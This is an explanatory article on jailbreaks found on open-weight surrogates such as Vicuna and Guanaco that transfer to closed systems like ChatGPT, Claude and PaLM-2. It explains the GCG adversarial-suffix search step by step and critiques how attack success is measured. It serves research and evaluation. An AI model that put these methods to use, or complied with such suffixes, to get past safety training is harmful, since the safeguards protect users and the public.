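# Attacks developed on open-weight models that transfer to closed AI systems

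## How attacks move from open models to closed ones: terms and measures

A transfer attack is an input that someone develops against one AI model and that also works against another. The most consequential transfer attacks go from open models to closed ones. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, run, inspect and modify the models. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are families of these open-weight models. Developers of closed systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights private and give customers access only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and some of those inputs also work on closed systems.

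Attack transfer is part of a long-running disagreement over releasing model weights. Developers who release weights argue that outside researchers find the weaknesses, which makes everybody's models safer. Critics answer that the same access yields attacks, some of which work against the models of companies that kept their own weights private and cannot recall anyone else's. The dispute depends partly on how often attacks transfer, and the published figures depend heavily on how researchers count transfers.

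### Refusals and the people who get around them

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large body of text. A second phase turns it into an assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes that phase as a mix of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers, and preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the answers that raters prefer. Safety training is the part of this phase that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and a response that declines is called a refusal. The model usually keeps the ability to produce the harmful answer. Training makes that answer unlikely, but the right input can make it likely again.

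A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email, and the model acts on them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish the two cases by whether the malicious party is the user or a third party whose data an honest user feeds to the model. A jailbreaker has no need for stealth, but the third party may have to work under tighter constraints and may never see how the model responds. A method that prepares the attack beforehand on another model should therefore suit the third party well.

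How an attacker does that work depends on access. With white-box access, he can read the weights and compute gradients, which show how fast and in what direction the model's output would change if its input changed slightly. With black-box access, he can only send inputs and see the outputs. An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, while a closed system gives its customers black-box access, often with filters between them and the model.

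### Surrogate, search, replay

Transfer lets an attacker use white-box methods against a black-box system. It takes three steps.

1. The attacker picks a surrogate, an accessible model that will stand in for the target.
2. He searches the surrogate for an input that defeats its safeguards. Gradients tell him which changes to the input look promising, and he runs the model to find out which of them actually help.
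3. He replays the finished input on the target, which he may never have queried before.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) describe nearly the same method in one sentence of *Transferability in Machine Learning*, except that their attacker had to train a substitute model, while an attacker today can download one.

In step two, an attacker can search over many requests at once to find a universal attack, one input that works with many different requests. The attacker can also search over several surrogates together, on the reasoning that an input that defeats all of them is more likely to work on a model that wasn't part of the search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did both in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

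The developer of the closed system sees nothing until step three. An attacker who probes the target directly may need many queries, which the developer can detect, slow down or stop by closing the account, but the developer can't do this to a search that runs on the attacker's own machine. The resulting attack must still take a form that the target's interface accepts. It is fairly easy to break a model by feeding it optimised numbers in place of text, but as Zou and colleagues note, public interfaces don't typically accept such input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks of this sort mostly fail to transfer even between open models.

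### Transfer before 2023

Researchers observed transfer in image recognition about ten years before the attacks on chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) got neural networks to mislabel images by altering them so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Networks with a different number of layers, or trained on an entirely separate set of images, also mislabeled some of them, so the errors were not all specific to a single training run.

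Their experiments already showed that transfer is uneven. They trained six classifiers to read handwritten digits, made adversarial examples for each, and tested these on the other five. The resulting error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer also depended on direction. Examples made for one of the simple linear classifiers fooled a network with two hidden layers 48% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 21%. Random noise of comparable or greater strength produced no errors on two of the six models, so the effect was more than general fragility. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that when several models mislabel the same adversarial example, they often give it the same wrong label.

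Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on systems whose internals they could not see. They had three commercial services (MetaMind, Amazon and Google) train classifiers for the researchers' own accounts. They could observe only the label each classifier gave to an input, so they sent in synthetic inputs, trained a local substitute on the returned labels, built adversarial examples on the substitute and submitted those to the services. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The companion paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reports 800 queries for the Amazon and Google attacks. The exact design of the substitute made relatively little difference. The attack also got past defences on the target that earlier work had found useful, because the attacker searched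 for adversarial examples on a substitute without those defences.

Transferable attacks took longer to develop for text models than for image models. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a token can only be swapped for another token, which makes it hard to follow a gradient. Zou and colleagues cite two early successes. In work from 2019, inputs made for a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, also worked on a larger version. In a 2023 result, about half of a set of short toxic prompts optimised on GPT-2 also worked on OpenAI's later davinci-002.

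Automated search mostly failed against models with safety training. Carlini and colleagues used two of the best methods then available to try to make models produce toxic text in the middle of an ordinary chat. The methods succeeded 12% to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, depending on the method and where in the prompt the attacker could write. On Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, the range was 0% to 8%.

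The failure of both search methods against Vicuna was weak evidence that safety training worked, because the methods also failed on most puzzles known to have solutions. Carlini and colleagues built these puzzles by brute force on GPT-2. The better method solved 11% of them and the other 3%, and allowing ten times as many tokens raised this only to about 31% and 10%. Attacks through images were much stronger, since pixels allow smooth changes, and they succeeded every time on all four open image-and-text models that the researchers tried. This led them to conjecture that a better text search would break text-only models as well. Within about a month, Zou and colleagues published one, and strings it found on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT and Bard. They guess that nobody had found such a method sooner because earlier work on text mostly tried to fool classifiers, where the altered text had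 to keep its meaning and a string of gibberish proved nothing.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it normally gives the share of *requests* for which an attack worked under rules the experimenters chose, and not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that work. Those rules can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

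A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged harmful. The simplest check counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three open-weight models, using 50 requests per model. One kind translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu. By the phrase check, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. A second language model, used as a judge, read the same answers and counted only 4 as harmful (2.7%), the lowest rate of the eight. The researchers also read the 50 answers selected from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

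Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a stricter judge to deal with this. It gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, then calculates the score as (s + c − 2) / 8, which ranges from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 and 5 gets 7/8. Compared with this judge and with human readers, earlier scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a poor answer.

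Judge models make mistakes too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six of them against human labels. On a set of 330 answers with the plain refusals taken out, one widely used judge had a precision of 64.7%, so humans rejected about a third of the successes that it reported. The best of the six wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures in that set, and 5.8% in a second set that included refusals. (Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the six judges, so the ranking needs some caution.)

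Errors of a few per cent matter a lot when an attack rarely works, and many transfer attacks rarely work. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If α is the true success rate, then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose a judge catches every real success and wrongly passes 5% of failures. An attack that truly works 2% of the time will then score 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 6.9%, and most of that is noise.

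Judge errors create two further problems for measuring transfer. First, a judge can err more often on one target than on another. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues construct, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges repeatedly mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance. Second, they suspect that attacks built from nonsense strings confuse models into rambling answers, which judges then label harmful. Gradient searches on a surrogate often produce such strings.

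An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries the experimenter allows. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try, and the experimenter records a success if any of four independent tries works. All four fail with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the measured success rate is about 34%, even though the attack itself hasn't improved. In general, if each try works with probability p, the success rate over K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

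The formula assumes that every request is equally easy, but real requests vary. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest. The average success rate per try is still 10%, but four tries now succeed on about 30% of requests, and no number of tries will get past 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how success rates vary across requests and finds that the ranking of two attacks can change as the number of tries grows. A ranking based on one try per request may therefore not predict how well each attack would work for someone who tries many times.

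Published comparisons have gone wrong by giving one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new method scored 89% and the gradient search of Zou and colleagues scored 31% on the same model. The gradient search was scored on one answer per request, while the new method was scored on the best of 392. With that many tries, a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

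Repeating a plain request can produce a harmful answer without any attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 gave no harmful answer to any of 50 plain requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, unchanged, at an ordinary randomness setting, all 50 succeeded by the phrase check and half by the judge model, though some of the output was incoherent or off topic. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on Llama 2 by asking 160 plain requests 50 times each with the randomness turned well up. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests reached 88%, but the two studies used different judges. Some of that 83% probably came from requests that were not really harmful, since the list included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. A transfer result therefore needs a control, in which the experimenter sends the target the same requests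 the same number of times without the attack.

An experimenter can test a single input, or count an attack as successful if any of several inputs gets the model to comply with a request. Zou and colleagues reported both versions, and for Google's PaLM 2 they also counted an attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers complied. For this reason, Angell and colleagues draw ten answers to each input and use two separate measures: the average judge score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score, which they call its success. The average is closer to what an attacker can expect from one message, and the maximum is closer to what he can get by asking repeatedly.

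**Choice of denominator.** The transfer rate depends on which attacks are counted. If 40 of 100 attacks work on the surrogate and 12 of those 40 also work on the target, the rate is 12% of all attacks, or 30% of those that worked on the surrogate. The 30% figure is the better guide to whether the two models share weaknesses. A company that wants to know its exposure would care more about how many of its own model's refusals fail.

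**What the target includes.** A closed system often includes more than a model. The developer may add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, and may use it on one product but not another. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like such a filter in Claude's chat interface but found none in the API. An attack on the chat product had to get past both the filter and the model, so a success rate measured through the API can overstate how well the same input would work on the product most people use.

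## The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard

The best-known transfer attack comes from an experiment Zou and colleagues published in summer 2023. They used two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request to make the model comply. They then sent the same suffixes to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), soon became standard. *HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for comparing attacks and defences, includes the transfer version of GCG.

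### Aiming at the first words

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. People who write jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that begins this way tends to go on and answer. Zou and colleagues considered targeting one particular harmful text instead, but saw two problems. A request usually has many possible answers, and the one the attacker picks may not be the one the model would most readily give. A suffix built around a single answer would also be useless for any other request.

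The restatement ties the model's agreement to the original request. Without it, the search could find a suffix that gets an opening "yes" by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

For a harmless example, imagine an assistant whose developer trained it never to give out pancake recipes. A user asks for one and the assistant declines. The attacker wants the reply to begin with "Yes, of course", which we can count as four tokens: "Yes", the comma, "of" and "course". (Real targets are longer, because they restate the request.) The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the four tokens in turn. GCG turns this product into a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible:

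L = −log p(target reply | request + suffix)

The logarithm is natural, and the vertical bar means "given". If each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.1, the opening has a probability of 0.1^4 = 0.0001, and the loss is 9.21. If a better suffix raises each token's probability to 0.5, the opening has a probability of 0.5^4 = 0.0625, and the loss falls to 2.77. The opening is now 625 times as likely, but the model will still produce it only one time in sixteen, so the search continues.

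A single unlikely token can keep the loss high. If the last three tokens each reach a probability of 0.9 but the first, "Yes", stays at 0.001, the loss is still 7.22. In a model with safety training, the first token is plausibly the hardest to make likely, because that is where a reply turns towards refusing or complying. Earlier attacks on models that accept images fit this idea, since they often succeeded by targeting only the first token.

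The loss measures only how likely the opening is, not whether the model then gives a real answer or how good that answer is. On Vicuna, the opening was usually enough to get a real answer. When the researchers searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, Vicuna complied with 99 of them.

### Why the search needs the weights

The suffixes in this experiment had 20 positions, each of which could hold any of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary. Each step therefore had 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token changes. Measuring exactly how a change affects the loss requires running the model on the changed input. At a thousand runs per second, checking every change would take almost 11 minutes per step, and the attack takes many steps.

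Access to the weights lets an attacker estimate the effects of many token changes at once. A model can represent each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks which token it is. Nobody can type a token that is 99% one word and 1% another, but the attacker can still calculate how the loss would change if the 1 shrank slightly and another entry grew. The gradient measures these changes, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every entry at every position. This gives the attacker 640,000 estimates using about as much compute as a few ordinary runs.

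These estimates are rough because they describe a tiny shift towards a new token, and the loss may respond quite differently when the whole token is swapped. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then draws a random sample from the shortlists, runs the model on each candidate, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process from there.

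Zou and colleagues acknowledge that most components of their method, GCG, had already been published. An earlier method called AutoPrompt also used gradients to shortlist tokens, but at each step it picked one position in advance and compared replacements only there. GCG compares replacements across all positions, for the same number of model runs. On Vicuna, both methods found a universal suffix that worked on 98% of requests that were not part of the search. On Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat model, GCG's suffix worked on 84% and AutoPrompt's on 35%. On the harder task of making Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, while two other earlier methods never succeeded.

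To make a suffix universal, the search adds up the losses over 25 requests, and also over the models when there are several surrogates. Adding losses across models is simplest when they share a vocabulary, because the gradients then refer to the same list of tokens. Vicuna and Guanaco both descend from Meta's LLaMA and use its vocabulary. But the finished suffix is ordinary text, so an attacker can send it to a model that splits text into tokens differently.

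### Which models were surrogates

People often describe the experiment as an attack developed on Llama 2 that broke ChatGPT. That is wrong about the surrogate. In the main transfer test, Zou and colleagues used three suffixes, and none came from Llama 2. Two came from separate searches on Vicuna in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The third came from a search on four models at once: the same two Vicunas and Guanaco in the same two sizes. (The introduction to the paper mentions only the smaller Guanaco, but the experimental section lists both.)

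The researchers used Llama-2-Chat in two other ways. They attacked it directly, with a search on its own weights, which produced the 84% above. They also tested the suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco on it and several other open models. Some of the confusion probably arises because the paper's opening figure shows the attack breaking Llama 2 as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

The suffixes worked almost every time on several open models that were not used to find them. They worked much less often on ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English chat model. On Pythia the success rate was also close to 100%, but a plain instruction to begin the reply with agreement had a similar success rate, so the Pythia result is not evidence of transfer.

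### Success rates on the closed models

The researchers tested the closed models on 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. An open model without safety training wrote these requests based on examples from the researchers. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model complied with.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
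| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request + suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Request + suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The model labeled "Claude 1" was Claude Instant 1. The second row's results are slightly inflated because they show the better of the two Vicuna suffixes for each target, while the third row's come from a single suffix.

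GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the 388 requests (about 31) without any attack, so the effect of a suffix on GPT-4 is the rise above 8.0%. The researchers also tried plainly instructing the models to begin with agreement. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 complied with 5.7% of requests, GPT-4 with 13.1%, and the other three models with none. Some of the suffixes contained fragments that resembled a clumsy version of the same instruction. However, the suffixes developed on Vicuna reached about 34% on both OpenAI models and 31.7% on PaLM-2, so they had an effect beyond that of the plain instruction.

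For the last row, the researchers tried up to four suffixes on each request, the three short ones and a long one that joined them, and stopped at the first success. The long suffix worked 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, far better than any short one. It worked only 24.2% of the time on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the long input and asked the user to clarify. On PaLM-2 it dropped to 14.4%.

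The four suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests to GPT-4. If their successes had been independent, at least one suffix would have worked on between 65% and 77% of the requests. (This is a range because the table omits the rate of the weaker Vicuna suffix.) The actual figure was 46.9%, and GPT-4 refused many requests whichever suffix was used. An attacker who made more suffixes in the same way would probably have gained less from each one.

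These numbers were alarming because the attacks took so few messages. On GPT-3.5, the attacks succeeded on 336 of the 388 requests with at most four messages each, and the search for them had been done entirely on other models.

The paper gives inconsistent attack success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table has 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, the overview of results has 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction has "up to 84%" for both models. Zou and colleagues do not explain the differences. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 are the same throughout. The table is the best source to quote because it states which suffixes and how many requests each figure is based on.

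The experiment's reputation rests partly on screenshots of the public chatbots, but its percentages don't describe those products. For Google, the researchers measured PaLM-2 and showed Bard only through examples. For OpenAI, they ran the examples on their website through the API, and Zou and colleagues warn there that the public ChatGPT page may behave slightly differently. For the Claude 2 screenshot, they prepared the conversation by hand before making the harmful request with the suffix. Without such preparation, their suffixes worked on Claude 2 for 8 of 388 requests.

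One of the researchers also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each and leaving the suffix in place. Nearly all of them then worked, so a person who combines transfer with a little manual effort can exceed the 86.6% success rate. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the suffix, because the researchers don't report results for the reworded requests without it.

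### Longer searches, and surrogates trained on Claude

A lower loss on the surrogates did not always mean better transfer. Zou and colleagues tested the suffix on closed models during the four-model search. In the first half, the loss fell steeply and the transfer rate rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the transfer rate started to fall. They read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search keeps improving on its own examples by exploiting details specific to them. The search seems to find weaknesses that many models share at first, and later mostly peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

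Attackers can't tell from the loss on the surrogates when to stop the search, so they have to guess or test on the target, and testing loses some of the stealth that makes transfer attractive. The researchers took the suffix with the lowest loss from each full-length search, so the short-suffix rates in the table may be lower than if they had stopped each search at the right time.

The researchers also searched for suffixes using LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes transferred better to closed models than suffixes from the other surrogates in that comparison. The published result is an average over the closed models, so it doesn't show whether the gain came mostly from Claude, as one might expect, or from all of them.

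### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

The attacks in the table succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and almost never on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues doubted that this showed developers getting better at safety, because they considered Vicuna in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and research on image classifiers had already established that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. The attacks may therefore have worked better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because the attackers had something close to a copy of GPT-3.5 but no copy of Claude.

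According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. It calculated the training loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, which pushed Vicuna towards ChatGPT's wording. The team also warned that it had not done enough to make Vicuna safe. Much of any tendency Vicuna had to refuse requests probably came from ChatGPT's refusals in those conversations, and Vicuna may have picked up the gaps in ChatGPT's refusals as well.

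The transfer table supports the idea less clearly. If imitation of GPT-3.5 were the main cause, suffixes from Vicuna alone should succeed noticeably more often against GPT-3.5 than against the other models. But their success rates were 34.3% against GPT-3.5, 34.5% against GPT-4 and 31.7% against PaLM-2. GPT-4 has the same developer and may have had similar training, which could explain its rate. Neither explanation applies to PaLM-2, although the researchers made more attempts against it. GPT-3.5 stands out only when the researchers add Guanaco to the search or combine suffixes.

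Guanaco is a separate problem for the hypothesis. *QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports training it on a variant of OASST1, a set of conversations whose collection guidelines forbid the use of GPT models. Yet the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco did 13 percentage points better on GPT-3.5 than either Vicuna suffix, and raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Imitation of ChatGPT can't explain these gains. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on more varied surrogates is more general. The gains could also be luck, because the researchers ran the four-model search only once, and searches from different random starting points can give quite different suffixes.

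Zou and colleagues left the question open. They wrote that the ultimate test would be to make similar copies of Claude, GPT-4 and other models and see whether the attack improved. Their Claude-trained surrogates are only a partial version of that test. They also noted that the attacks worked to some extent on models probably built in very different ways, and suggested that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar text. Other researchers have since tested the effect of distillation directly on open models, where they could control the training.

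### Limits of the design

The percentages for different companies are not comparable. For the GPT and Claude models, the researchers turned randomness off, so each suffix got one answer per request. For PaLM-2 they kept the default randomness, since it produced harmful answers more often, and counted a success if any of eight answers to an input was harmful. With four suffixes, PaLM-2 could therefore give up to 32 answers to a request before it counted as a failure. The single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco scored 36.1% on PaLM-2, which could mean that as few as 5.4% of individual answers were harmful, if all requests were equally easy, or as many as 36.1%, if each request either always worked or never did. Repetition alone doesn't explain PaLM-2's score, since it answered none of the requests without a suffix, apparently also with eight tries each. But the scores of 66.0% for PaLM-2 and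 46.9% for GPT-4 don't show that PaLM-2 was easier to break.

The last row of the table has a related weakness, because the attack got up to four different inputs per request and the control got only one. A fairer control would have sent four harmless rewordings of each request. This might have closed part of the gap on GPT-4, where even the request alone worked 8.0% of the time, but it could hardly have closed much of the 85-point gap on GPT-3.5.

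Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, and noted that deciding this may take human judgement. They report no error rate for their judgements. This matters most for Claude 2's 2.1% success rate. If the judging wrongly counted 2% of Claude 2's failures as successes, that alone would produce about 8 successes, which is all there were. The zero success rate for the bare requests is weak evidence against such errors, because it only shows that the judging handled plain refusals correctly, not the rambling replies that nonsense strings may provoke.

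The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. The companies have since retired the closed models in the table, so outside researchers can no longer test them. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, has a shutdown date of 13 September 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version and 26 March 2026 for the GPT-4 version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has 6 November 2024 for Claude Instant 1 and 21 July 2025 for Claude 2. Google (2024) closed its PaLM API on 15 August 2024, although the notice did not cover its cloud platform, Vertex AI. The table describes systems from 2023, and newer systems need their own tests. Anyone who kept the weights of Vicuna and Guanaco can still rerun the search.

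## Theories of why an attack transfers

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on models that OpenAI and Google had trained separately. A good explanation should also account for a 2024 case in which attacks that looked likely to transfer did not.

### Image jailbreaks that stayed on one model

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text and replies in text. One common design joins an existing vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, to an existing language model, which writes the reply. A small connector converts the encoder's numbers into a form that the language model can use. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open-weight models, mostly of this design. They adjusted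 an image in small steps, using gradients, until a model that saw it would answer many different harmful requests.

Every image worked on the model used to make it but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then made single images that broke eight models at once, but these failed on every model outside the eight. In text attacks, adding Guanaco to the surrogate models had seemed to help transfer.

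Images transferred only between closely related models. Among models that had the same starting weights and differed only in how much extra training data they had seen, an image made on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made on. Transfer also weakened as a model was trained further. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from about 30% to about 40%. An image made using eight closely related models as surrogates usually worked almost as well as possible on a ninth.

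One related model resisted even the eight-model attack. It had the same starting weights and training data as one of the models the attack broke, but its training began with the connector alone and only later included the language model. The other models' connectors and language models were trained together from the start. This suggests that the connector largely determines whether an image attack transfers.

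### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, published an explanation that depends on where the attacker makes the change. An input attack alters what goes into the model, such as the text a chatbot receives. A representation attack alters the numbers the model computes from its input at an inner layer. They argue that input attacks can transfer, but representation attacks can't unless the two models arrange these numbers in much the same way.

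They prove this for a very simple case. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of that list with weights w:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

Network B scrambles the same list with an invertible matrix Q, meaning a transformation that can be undone, such as a rotation. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights are Qᵀw, which exactly undo the scrambling:

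(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x) = f(x)

A and B therefore give the same output for every input, so an input attack on one transfers perfectly to the other.

Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the representation. A's output changes by w·δ, while B's changes by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). These changes are the same for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning that Q leaves the weights unchanged, which an arbitrary Q won't do.

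For example, suppose H = 2, a higher output means more harm, and A has the weights (3, 4). If A represents an input as (1, 2), its output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. If Q is a quarter turn, B represents the same input as (2, −1) and has the weights (4, −3), so its output is also 11. The most damaging change of length 1 against A is (0.6, 0.8). Adding it to both models' representations raises A's output to 16 but leaves B's at 11. If Q were a half turn, the same attack would lower B's output to 6.

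Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens on average when Q is a random rotation (or reflection) and the attacker uses the strongest attack on A. Let R be the harm to B divided by the harm to A. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes B in the wrong direction, and the average of R is zero. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is approximately

√(2 / (πH))

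Several common models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4,096. The formula then gives √(2/12,868) ≈ 0.01247, so on average about 1.2% of the effect carries over, in a random direction. Quadrupling H halves this average. Only the chance of a large effect falls exponentially, although one heading in the paper describes the harm itself that way. At H = 4,096, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over at less than three in a billion.

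The proof is more informative about representation attacks than about input attacks. Two networks that compute the same function are by definition vulnerable to the same inputs, but Vicuna and GPT-4 compute different functions, so the proof doesn't explain why a suffix found on one should work on the other. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data for similar goals end up with similar functions, but that is a separate assumption. They also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

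### Testing the theory

Researchers first trained ten copies of a small image classifier on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. They then looked for a single alteration that would make the networks mistake images of one class for another. When they altered the pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. When they altered the numbers at an inner layer, the attack worked on the networks used in the search but had much less effect on the rest. Attacks at the earliest layer they tried still transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there.

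For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are optimised numbers that an attacker feeds to a model in place of tokens. Public chatbots don't accept them. The team optimised soft prompts on eight open-weight models, grouped by how many numbers represent each token, and tried each prompt on the other models in its group, where most had no effect.

The soft prompts did transfer between models with a common origin. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts made on one often worked just as well on others. The models' representations pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Fine-tuning apparently changes Q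 very little, so an attack on the representations still works afterward.

The soft-prompt evidence has two weaknesses. First, the attacks were unstable. Results varied a lot between random starts even on the model the researchers had attacked, so some of the failures on other models may reflect weak attacks. Second, the researchers didn't run a text attack on the same eight models for comparison. They relied on success rates from Zou and colleagues, who used other models and judged answers differently.

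They ran text attacks on 16 vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They used the GCG method to search for a suffix on two of the models, then tried it on the other 14 without any image. Text attacks did transfer between these models, which are of a kind that had resisted image jailbreaks. But the same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another, and the theory doesn't explain why. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models with the same language model, and the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference. Because the 16 models contained only a few families of language model, some of the successes were transfers between near-copies.

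Some of the most effective suffixes made the target's reply less like the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, but still produced a harmful answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such suffixes encode a general way to override instructions. If so, the effect that transfers is broader than eliciting the particular words the search targeted.

### Is an image an input?

To explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer, Gupta and colleagues have to treat them as representation attacks, even though they count altered pixels as an input attack when the target is an image classifier. They argue that text is the native input of the language model inside a vision-language model. An image reaches the language model only after a connector has turned it into internal representations, and each vision-language model learns its own connector.

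This theory risks being circular, because one could call any attack that fails to transfer a representation attack. But some of the evidence is independent of the transfer results. Gupta and colleagues compared the outputs of different models' connectors for the same pictures and found no pair of models that was closely aligned. They also optimised the connector's output directly, bypassing the encoder and the connector, and these attacks did transfer to other models. The 2024 study's result for the model with the differently trained connector also supports the theory.

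Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that image jailbreaks transfer poorly because an image gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colours and 256 levels of each, has about 10^1,900,000. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or even of eight at once, and works on no others. This would explain why breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), gives a similar account, in which image jailbreaks rely on features specific to one model and stop working after small changes.

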